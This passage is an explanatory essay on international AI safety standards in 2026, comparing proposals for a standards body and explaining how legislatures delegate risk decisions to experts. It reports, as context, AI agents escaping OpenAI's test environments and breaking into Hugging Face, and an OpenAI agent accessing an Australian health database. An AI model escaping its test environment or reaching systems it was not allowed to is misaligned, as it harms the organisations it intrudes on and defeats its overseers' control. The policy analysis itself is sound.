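# International AI safety standards and how elected officials, experts and the public could set them

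## What AI safety standards are and who sets them now

An AI safety standard is a written, agreed specification of what an AI system, or the company that builds it, must do to keep people from harm. Older industries have many such standards, which set, for example, how long a fire door must hold or how often an airline must inspect an engine. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, compares the standards it would like AI developers to adopt to building codes and fire standards. The comparison fits the form of these standards but overstates how much is known about what they should contain, because AI developers have only a few years of incidents to learn from, whereas fire engineers had centuries of fires.

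The arguments in 2026 are about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly that September, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, where the chief executives of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both asked for common international standards. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, ABC News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

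### Standards, laws, codes and company policies

Suppose a company is about to release a new model, and someone has to test whether it would help a user make a biological weapon. Several kinds of documents can be relevant to that test, and people tend to call them all "rules".

A standard would specify which tasks the test includes, who grades the answers, and what score counts as real help to an attacker. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Legislatures pass laws, which are usually general. A law might require developers of the largest models to assess the risk of catastrophic misuse without specifying how. A government agency can use powers the law gives it to add binding details in a regulation, such as a deadline for submitting the results.

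A code of practice is a guide to good conduct that companies can choose to sign, and it often shows them how to meet a legal duty. The European Union has one for general-purpose models under its AI Act, and OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* lists the company as the first in the United States to have signed. Finally, a company can write its own safety policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and change it at any time. In this kind of policy, a developer commits in advance to what it will do if the weapons test goes badly.

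In practice, the documents rely on one another. OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which takes its scope from a California law and the EU AI Act and draws on ISO 42001, a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. OpenAI explains in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that the Preparedness Framework sets out how it manages the most serious risks, while the governance framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. The governance framework therefore combines legal requirements, a voluntary standard and the company's own promises, but courts can enforce only the legal requirements.

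A California bill, AB 1864, shows how a voluntary specification can become a legal requirement. It would require companies that make DNA to order, and manufacturers of the machines that do it, to follow existing federal screening standards. It adds no new screening method. Lehane (2026), who runs global affairs at OpenAI, lists it in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* among four bills that the state legislature had passed and OpenAI had decided to support.

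### Three kinds of standard

Some AI safety standards, such as ISO 42001, cover how a company manages itself. A management standard for the weapons test would require the company to put someone in charge of the test, keep records, and review the result before release. An outside auditor can check all this from documents and interviews, which is a large part of the appeal. But a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous model, because a management standard puts no limit on the model itself.

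A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which the rules require extra safeguards or a halt. For biological weapons, it might be the point at which a model gives a novice help that otherwise only a specialist could give. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for common global tests of two dangers, misuse and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted common standards for testing and human oversight so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). If one country's testers give a model expert prompts and another's use a list of simple questions, a third government can learn very little from the two scores.

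Safety thresholds can apply before a model is released. OpenAI says it now requires a check of whether its models behave as intended before staff use them widely inside the company. Lehane describes this step for a model named Astra. He also wants governments to agree on the point at which development should slow or stop.

The remaining kind of standard, incident reporting, sets out which events count as incidents, who must report them to whom, and how fast. In the running example, an incident might be a user getting past a released model's safeguards and obtaining help with a weapon. Xinhua quotes no finished reporting scheme from the Security Council meeting, but every speaker from outside government wanted some form of one. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of an incident and a shared way of reporting it.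 Altman wanted secure channels between governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts.

They did not all mean the same thing. Lehane proposes that developers promptly notify the affected parties in writing when a model under development gets round another organisation's security and reaches its protected systems. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, went much further at the Council and suggested compulsory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI system did. Notifying a victim embarrasses a developer somewhat, but sharing a full trace could also expose trade secrets or show the next attacker what worked.

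Incident reporting may be the easiest of the three to agree on, because two governments can tell each other about an accident without first agreeing on how much risk is tolerable. The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow deal on AI incidents between the United States and China among that September's developments.

### Who would decide what

Under many proposals for setting these standards, elected officials decide which risks are acceptable, experts turn that decision into measurable requirements, and the public has a say in both. This split follows an older distinction between risk assessment, the factual estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is, and risk management, the decision about what risk to accept and what to do about it. For example, biologists and testers should assess whether a model helps a novice with a pathogen, but whether faster medical research justifies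 a small chance of such help is a value judgment on which a biologist's vote should count no more than anyone else's.

The companies say they agree. Altman told the Security Council that "the most important decisions" could not be left to laboratories in San Francisco and had to be shaped "through democratic processes and by governments accountable to the people that they serve", ABC News reported. OpenAI had said more bluntly, in a statement reproduced by the regulatory news service MLex, that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules and safeguards.

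Such statements are good evidence of what companies think they ought to say, but weaker evidence of what they will accept. ABC News also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the week after their leaders first called for the industry to "pace the frontier". Regulation may suit the largest firms because it could make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up, a possibility Axios raises in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

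Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, that would stop every release, because no finite set of tests can show that a risk is zero. Stanciuc also reports Altman's more usable working rule, that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. Someone must still decide how strong that case has to be. That is a political decision, and a developer with a model to sell is badly placed to make it.

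### The case for international rules, and the case for national ones

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped OpenAI's test environments and broke into Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel gave an account of the episode as the General Assembly opened in September. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed a separate case in which an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation describes both events as part of the context for the meeting. Delangue cited the attack on his company in arguing for stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosure.

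The break-in counts against any standard that applies only from the day of release, because the agents were still being tested. The Australian case shows the problem of borders more directly. Australians have no vote on how a company in San Francisco tests its software, and an Australian law about products on sale in Australia might not have applied to the agent. Bengio told the Council that AI working outside human control was a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

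Lehane argues that models, research and expertise already travel globally, and he expects open models, which anyone can download and run, to approach the capabilities of today's most advanced models. A country that requires its own developers to run the biological weapons test gains little protection against untested models trained elsewhere.

If one country requires an expensive test and its neighbour requires nothing, developers also have a reason to move, and the neighbour has a reason to keep its rules light. Lehane alludes to this when he asks that an American framework avoid "driving innovation overseas". The worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction, and it suits companies that want lighter rules at home. One small piece of evidence against it is that OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California and the European Union, so at least one developer has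 responded to differing rules by writing a

 document that covers both instead of moving.

Supporters of national rules stress accountability, because voters can remove a government whose AI policy they dislike but have no such power over an international committee. Altman's appeal to governments "accountable to the people that they serve" is in effect an appeal to national governments, since no other kind answers to an electorate in that way. Some states reach the same conclusion on grounds of sovereignty. Russia's deputy UN ambassador told the Security Council that countries should decide at national level how humans keep control of AI, and that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua. Council members already disagreed over central governance and national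 frameworks when they debated AI in September 2025, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

The other argument for national rules is that they let governments experiment. Nobody yet knows which safety requirements work, and if every country adopted the same set, they would all share its mistakes. Lehane makes this case for American states, whose laws can show "what workable safeguards look like" before Congress copies the good ones, which he calls reverse federalism. One of the California bills he backs, SB 813, would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks. If the scheme fails, other governments can learn from it with little harm to themselves. He adds that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills it now supports, and changed its mind after a recent jump in what models could do. When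 views change like this, rules are easier to amend in one legislature than in a treaty with a hundred parties.

The value of experimenting is a good argument for letting places set their own standards when a failed experiment hurts only the place that tried it. That is roughly true of age checks for chatbots, but not of the biological weapons test, because one country's lax threshold puts every country at risk. OpenAI itself would allow state experiments on frontier safety only for a time, since its *Public policy agenda* supports overriding state laws in that area once a comprehensive federal framework exists.

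As a compromise, countries could share measurements but decide for themselves how much risk to accept. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, calls for national and international standards that complement each other, with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. This answers much of the argument from accountability. But two governments could see the same test result and accept different levels of a risk that crosses borders, leaving the stricter country exposed to the risk the other accepted. Amodei suggests narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. These would solve the problem for a few dangers about which countries already hardly disagree.

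### Who sets the rules in 2026

AI companies mostly set their own safety standards. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks, and calls the result a fragmented system of private governance. For the weapons test, the developer usually designs the test, runs it, decides what counts as failure and decides whether to release the model. OpenAI promises to slow or stop when going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but it also decides which risks are unacceptable.

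Laws set some AI safety standards. California has SB 53, which OpenAI's governance framework cites; New York has the RAISE Act; and the EU has the AI Act. Congress has passed no equivalent. Altman told Axios that when he first testified in 2023, he had expected Congress to establish a basic framework. He attributed its inaction to the pace of the technology and the difficulty of knowing what to regulate.

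Governments have also built some expertise of their own in AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Britain's is called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff examine models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, which gives officials evidence that doesn't come from the developer. In a submission included in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it has worked with both institutes, and with the private testers METR and Apollo, as an extra check on key risks. Its agreement with CAISI is voluntary, however, and in its *Public policy agenda* the company asks for a law that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. A voluntary agreement gives an institute no power to stop a release, even if it finds that the model can help with a weapon.

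No body above the level of states and the EU has authority over frontier models. The International Organization for Standardization publishes voluntary standards. The UN's scientific panel gives advice, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first session scheduled for Geneva in July 2026, is a forum for discussion. Proposals for something stronger multiplied during the year. In July, Sam Altman suggested a US-led forum of governments and independent experts (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a standards body of their own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

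## Proposals for an international AI standards body

By November 2026, company chiefs, academics, heads of government and the UN Secretary-General had put forward at least eight proposals for setting international AI safety standards. Nearly all include common tests for frontier models. They differ on or leave open who would belong to the standards body, who would make its decisions, what its standards would cover, how it would check that developers follow them, and what a member would gain by joining or lose by breaking the rules.

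*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) grouped the jobs an international body might do into four models: a commission that builds scientific consensus about risks, an organisation that sets standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a collaborative that gives more countries access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. The UN's scientific panel now does much of the consensus-building. Most of the 2026 proposals concern standard-setting, but Altman's proposed body would also distribute access. Combining these two jobs creates conflicting incentives, because a standards organisation is more useful the more developers it covers, including reckless ones, while a body that distributes powerful models has good reason to keep them from reckless developers.

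### Proposals from the companies

On 13 May, hours before President Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, Lehane told reporters in Washington that OpenAI would support a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear energy and already includes China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He suggested building it by connecting CAISI with the AI safety institutes that other countries are creating.

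This plan could start without a treaty, and with people who already test models. Part of it already exists. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) points to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which national institutes are developing shared approaches to testing. But joining a network would not give an institute the power to stop a release, so each government would still need its own law to act on a bad result.

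Lehane added that compulsory government evaluation, which OpenAI also wants, would allow testing in a classified setting. Classified testing is hard to reconcile with a network that includes China, because another country's institute would need the most sensitive details of a weapons test to repeat it. The White House was a more immediate obstacle. Its officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI, and the administration was preparing an executive order that favoured voluntary review of models before release.

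A month later, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, met at Évian in France, and on 17 June they had a working lunch with the heads of several AI companies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work in "close cooperation with the international democratic community", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Lehane had wanted the body to include China, but Hassabis's wording seems to exclude it. Neither man explained what would happen to a developer that ignored the standards.

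Brookings, a Washington research institution whose donors include Google and Meta, said the companies made the offer to avoid facing different rules in every country. Amodei asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Brookings nevertheless advised the G7 to accept the offer with two changes. Governments and civil society should help write the standards, and the result should be enforceable, because otherwise it is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

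The Brookings proposal cites two precedents for enforceable standards. The Financial Action Task Force's blacklist cuts countries off from financial markets, and national banking regulators enforce the Basel Committee's capital rules. (Brookings dates the committee to the aftermath of the 2008 crisis, but central bankers founded it in 1974.) Both examples support the claim that a body without treaty powers can make countries comply.

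Brookings' other idea is less convincing. It wants the standards to cover both technical matters and how companies behave in the market, including whether they give smaller developers access to computing power. It fears that purely technical standards would let governments appear to act while the companies carried on as before. That is a fair worry about standards for how AI programs connect to one another, but a capability threshold is also technical and can keep a profitable product off the market. Adding competition policy would also give governments much more to disagree about before they had agreed on a single safety test.

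Altman proposed a US-led forum in the *Financial Times* at the start of July, SiliconANGLE reported. It would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks and, as an incentive, make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Government representatives would sit on it with independent technical experts and others. He described it as "a governance mechanism over the labs" that would guard against commercial pressure to race.

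Countries that joined and followed the standards would get access to frontier models, while those that refused might not. This incentive would probably work well on countries that need American models and have none of their own. It would do little to influence China, which has its own developers, and it would weaken everywhere if freely downloadable models came close to the best ones, as Lehane expects. It is also unclear what OpenAI would lose by breaking the rules, since it already has access to its own models.

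The offer also depends on the US government. In June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access had briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A government thinking of joining Altman's forum to gain access would want some assurance that its hospitals and banks could not lose it in the same way, and a company can't give that assurance.

SiliconANGLE calls enforcement "the open question" about the forum, because developers train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into. To reward those who follow the rules, the forum has to be able to identify them.

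Amodei has argued for rules closer to those of the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it and can later ground the aircraft. A regulator with similar powers over AI could block a developer from releasing a model until it passed the biological weapons test, and could withdraw the model if new evidence turned up. No other company proposal gives a government so much power over a particular product. But an American AI regulator would have no authority over a laboratory in Shenzhen or Paris.

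At the UN in September, Amodei asked only for common tests and a few narrow agreements. The two positions are compatible. Aviation works in a similar way, with countries agreeing on minimum standards through a UN agency and national regulators certifying the aircraft. But the United States does not yet have a strict national regulator for AI that could carry out a narrow UN agreement.

### An agency that starts without the superpowers

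Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, both served on the UN's AI advisory body. They published their proposal in July, the week the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva. Replying in part to Altman, they said his forum was better than "leaving every country to improvise alone", but pointed out that his article never mentioned the UN.

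Chesterman and Hall want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain a shared body of evidence and support common standards for safety testing, incident reporting and monitoring. It would also help governments learn to regulate AI and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks, but it would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall would let a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and "responsible companies" begin the work, because waiting for every country to agree could take forever. They name Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and Singapore among the states that could lead. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but don't think either should be able to delay the start.

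Chesterman and Hall criticise clubs of powerful states because only the UN gives every country a seat, yet they propose to begin with a group that would leave many countries out. They answer that the agency would build legitimacy over time. This may well be right, since many international bodies began small.

The harder problem is that a coalition without the United States and China would have limited leverage, since it would be writing standards mostly for models that other countries build. Its members are large customers for those models and could together refuse to buy any that had not passed the agency's tests, though Chesterman and Hall do not propose this. Their agency would have no power to inspect developers or penalize those that stay away, so at first it would depend on companies wanting its approval.

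They are clearer about who should decide. They want companies to be "part of the conversation, but not owners of it". They want scientists to supply evidence, but would not ask them to settle political questions alone, such as who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. This applies the division between risk assessment and risk management to an institution. They leave the voting rules to a later blueprint.

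### The Call for Control

On 21 September, two days before the Security Council meeting on AI, a group of leaders published a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It had 22 signatories that day, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and prime minister signing for Finland. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries. The United States, China, France and Britain had not signed, and the statement remained open for others to join.

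In the statement, the leaders mainly call for action from three audiences. They call for companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for evaluators to do their work. This is an odd request to make of companies, which can promise to test their models, because only a government can make testing mandatory. Several of the signatories lead governments that could propose such a law at home, but the statement does not commit them to doing so.

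They call for governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also call for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

The leaders said the institution should be able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", though a government can explore an idea for years without acting on it. If a laboratory reported that its newest model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, the institution would call the governments together to work out what to do next, but it would have no power of its own to halt the model.

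That is a weak emergency brake, especially if the meeting takes weeks to arrange. But it keeps the political decision with governments, and it may be about as much as states would accept from a new body. The wording on verification is also careful, since an institution that "enables" verification might only agree on methods that states then apply to themselves.

### The Paris Call

President Macron of France hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them joining by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed.

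The reported number of signatories changed during November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups for 9 November. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, because it omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

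OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were on both lists. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google was absent even though Hassabis had asked for an international standards body five months earlier.

The versions also differ in wording. In the Canadian version, the signatories agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version and the French one, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification" to that list. The Canadian page may reproduce an earlier draft. The difference matters little, because the Dutch version uses the word only in that sentence and sets up no way for one state to verify another's compliance.

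The verbs are stronger than those in the Call for Control, and the signatories chose them carefully. They "commit" to the following:

- Everyone who signed is to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, with independent outside evaluation.
- Developers are to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- Developers are to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use".
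- Governments are to offer whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns.

The shutdown commitment is probably the most useful, because it covers models still in testing, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The commitment to strict compliance is weaker than it sounds, because it adds nothing where no national authority has set or recognised a standard. The United States, for example, still has no federal law that sets one.

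Other provisions are worded more weakly. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove the safeguards from models they have downloaded. On incident reporting, the signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents consistently and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Seven weeks after the calls for incident reporting at the Security Council, the signatories in Paris had not yet committed to exploring a mechanism.

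The commitment on outside testing is hedged the most. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could refuse every evaluator and still argue that it had kept the commitment.

Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, and she points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The text sets no capability threshold at which signatories must stop, no deadline, and no penalty for breaking a commitment. It also leaves open who would run the "structured framework for cooperation" that the signatories promise to establish.

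The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, outsiders could compare developers on roughly equal terms for the first time, and customers and journalists would put pressure on companies with bad results. But each developer would still decide which of its findings were too sensitive to publish.

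Two weeks later, in a video message to a summit in Barbados, Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles before they could enter a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This would give the Paris Call real force, since few developers could afford to lose Europe's customers. The principles would also have to be drafted much more precisely. If a regulator refused a product because its maker had failed to do something "where appropriate", it would have trouble defending the refusal in court.

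### The Secretary-General's framework

At the Barbados summit, which the UN and the Barbadian government hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he asked member states to "develop within the next year" a framework "backed by independent and credible oversight". But in the UN's own news report, which allAfrica republished, he asked them only to "begin discussions". States could satisfy that request with a single meeting, whereas the one-year deadline would require an agreed text by November 2027.

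Guterres has no power to impose either. He leaves office at the end of December, and in late November the UN had not yet chosen his successor, who will inherit the deadline. A report by the news agency AFP, published in The Express Tribune, called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

The multilateral framework Guterres proposed would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that they could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that companies must be accountable too. He argued that people trust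 aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He did not say who would provide the independent oversight or what it could do to a company that refused to cooperate.

Altman offers members access to frontier models, while Guterres's framework includes support to help every country put the measures into practice. Guterres has also proposed a global fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants in Bridgetown added a plan for regional pools of the specialised chips that AI runs on. Money for testing might attract governments that have no frontier developers and would otherwise see little reason to join, though the fund is still a proposal.

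The usual argument for including every country is fairness. The July session of the Global Dialogue included 111 countries that had never taken part in any discussion on AI. There is also a technical argument, because the UN's scientific panel reported in November that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. If a few rich countries wrote the biological weapons test in English, a model could pass it and still answer the same dangerous question in Yoruba. Guterres made a related point to the Dialogue in July. According to the United Nations, he said that if countries align on how to test systems, "safety travels with the technology".

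Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed when asked whether an AI laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a laboratory's models in an emergency, and said this should be "a condition of the sale". She did not want to wait for a framework. A buyer can write such a condition into a contract without anyone else's agreement, but a country of fewer than 300,000 people has little bargaining power on its own. The switch also would not stop an agent that the country had never bought, as in the Australian case.

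### Comparing the designs

The table puts the same five questions to each proposal. "Open" marks a question to which the proposers have given no clear answer.

| Proposal | Members | Who decides | What it would set | How it would check | What members gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's linked institutes (May) | Countries with safety institutes, including China | US leads | Global safety standards | Tests by national institutes | Open |
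| Hassabis's standards body (June) | US and other democracies | US leads | Common AI standards | Open | Open |
| Altman's forum (July) | Governments, independent experts, others | US leads | Accepted standards, analysis of risks | Open | Access to the technology |
| Amodei's aviation-style rules | One country at a time | National regulator | Binding safety rules | Review by the regulator | Developer could lose permission to release |
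| Chesterman and Hall's agency (July) | Willing states and others at first | Open | Standards for testing, incidents and monitoring | Open | Shared information, help with regulation |
| Call for Control (September) | UN member states | States, meeting when a threshold is crossed | Standards | Institution would "enable verification" | Open |
| Paris Call (November) | States, companies and groups that sign | National authorities | Common framework for evaluation | Outside evaluators, "where appropriate" | No penalty |
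| UN framework (November) | All UN member states | Member states | Safety measures, common testing | Independent oversight, body not named | Help putting it into practice |

Enforcing a standard requires a way to detect when a developer has broken it and a way to penalize the developer. Altman proposes a reward that a forum could withdraw, but no inspectors. The Paris signatories have evaluators at least some of the time, but no penalties that the evaluators' findings would trigger. Only Amodei's regulator would have both powers, and only within its own country.

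Governments could close their markets to any frontier model that a qualified outside evaluator has not tested, which would combine Macron's market condition with the evaluators in his declaration. They could also certify whole countries instead of single models. Either approach would require governments to agree on what counts as a pass, and so far they have agreed only that there should be tests.

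Under the Paris Call, elected governments would have the final word, at least in the democracies that signed, because complying means meeting whatever standards national authorities set or recognise. This is less certain under the US-led proposals. Only Americans could vote out the government leading the body, but the body's standards would also decide which models reach people in countries such as Canada and Kenya. This may not matter much if Washington only chairs the meetings and pays for the staff, but it matters a great deal if Washington can overrule other members on how much risk is acceptable. Neither Hassabis nor Altman seems to have explained which kind of leadership he meant.

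A UN body would avoid domination by one country, but many of its member governments are unelected. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which both signed the Call for Control, are monarchies. A democracy that wants its own voters to have the final word would therefore want to keep the right to set stricter rules at home. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call would take that right away.

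Companies have the strongest position in the Paris Call, under which "policy makers, researchers and developers" commit to establishing the evaluation framework together. The Call for Control instructs companies, among others, and gives them no explicit role in the institution that states would explore. Chesterman and Hall would let companies join the founding coalition but not run it. Altman's list of participants ends with "others", which could include OpenAI.

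There is good reason to involve developers in designing the tests, because they know their models better than anyone else and tests written without them could be out of date before they are first used. But the Paris Call does not separate designing a test from deciding what score is safe enough. Governments could accept developers' help with the design and still decide for themselves what counts as a pass and when an outside evaluator must be given access.

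## How elected officials delegate technical decisions to experts

To decide what counts as a pass on a test that other people design, governments have to delegate one part of the decision and keep the rest. Delegation means that elected officials give an expert body a defined decision, with conditions and a way to take it back. Legislatures do this all the time, because few of their members know technical details such as how thick the wall of a reactor vessel should be.

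### The steps, and how each can fail

A legislature starts by setting a goal and, ideally, the level of risk it will tolerate. For the biological weapons test, the goal might be that no released model gives a novice serious help with a pathogen, and the tolerable risk might be a maximum yearly chance that someone carries out an attack with a model's help. Legislatures usually state the goal and leave out the number. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the US Clean Air Act requires air quality limits with "an adequate margin of safety". Vague wording attracts votes because members who disagree about how much risk to allow can all support it. The experts then have to choose the level, and voters may never learn who chose it.

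The law must also give some body a mandate, meaning the power to make certain decisions and the money and staff to make them well. The mandate should be narrow enough that the body doesn't end up making political choices, but wide enough that it can do more than write reports. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that CAISI, the American testing institute, has strong technical staff but no role fixed in law, and that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it.

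The experts then draft measurable requirements, usually in committees. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work or recently worked for the companies that develop them, and they may unintentionally favour tests that those companies' products will pass. Experts also tend to measure what is easy to measure. Grading a model's answers to virology questions is much simpler than watching novices use the model in a laboratory, so a committee could write a precise standard for the wrong thing.

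Officials can adopt, amend or reject the experts' draft. They might sign it unread, or change a number for political reasons and present the result as science. In 2008 scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended an ozone limit of 60 to 70 parts per billion, and the head of the agency set it at 75. The law left the final judgment to him, but anyone could see that he had departed from the advisers' range because they had published it.

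Courts and review clauses are meant to correct mistakes. Courts check whether the expert body stayed within its mandate and followed the required procedure, but they are slow, and judges are rarely technical experts. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, American judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so a vaguely worded AI law would leave many of its details to judges. A review clause requires someone to re-examine a rule after a fixed time. Without one, a divided legislature can leave an outdated threshold in place for years. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that a government agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover.

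### Where facts end and values begin

The best-known account of how to divide the work between officials and experts is the US National Research Council's 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. Critics had accused regulators of cancer-causing chemicals of bending the science to fit decisions they had already made, and an industry group wanted to move the science to a separate central panel. The Council's committee separated risk assessment (estimating a harm) from risk management (deciding whether to accept it).

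Scientists assess the risk of a chemical in four steps. They ask whether the substance can cause harm, how the harm grows with the dose, and how much of the substance people encounter, and then they combine the answers into an overall estimate with its uncertainties. Testers could assess the biological weapons risk in the same order. They would ask whether a model can help with a weapon, how much that help raises an attacker's chance of success, and how many people with the intent would have access to the model. Intelligence agencies are better suited than computer scientists to answer the last question.

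The committee wanted a clear distinction between the two tasks but advised against putting them in separate institutions. It thought assessors who never spoke to the decision-makers would answer questions the decision-makers had not asked.

One objection is that expert estimates already contain value choices. The committee itself listed about 50 points where an assessor must choose between scientifically plausible assumptions. For example, if a substance gives rats tumours at high doses, someone must decide how to extrapolate to the low doses that people receive, and the data often fit several curves. The philosopher Richard Rudner had argued more generally in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide how much evidence is enough to accept it. That decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A tester who declares that an AI model gives "no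 meaningful help" with a pathogen has made the same kind of decision on behalf of the public.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others act on it. This works for the final announcement but not for earlier choices, as Heather Douglas argued in 2000 with the example of pathologists who had to classify ambiguous slides of rat liver. AI testers similarly have to decide how many attempts to give a model, how skilled the person prompting it should be, and whether to count a refusal as an inability. A probability that depends on many such choices also depends on the values behind them.

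A more practical reply is to make the choices openly and in advance. The 1983 committee recommended written guidelines on which assumptions assessors should use when the science is unsettled, so that they would treat every chemical alike and outsiders could criticise the assumptions. Elected officials can't choose every prompt in a weapons test, but they can instruct testers to assume a skilled and patient attacker. This accepts most of Rudner's point but keeps the division of labour. Politicians give instructions at the start as well as making the decision at the end.

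### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, officials decide that a new model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of some serious harm, such as an attack that kills hundreds of people. They ask experts to estimate the risk. The most worried expert puts it at 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the limit. The least worried puts it at 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the limit. Both experts have seen the same test results, but they disagree about how many attackers exist and how much a model's advice would help them.

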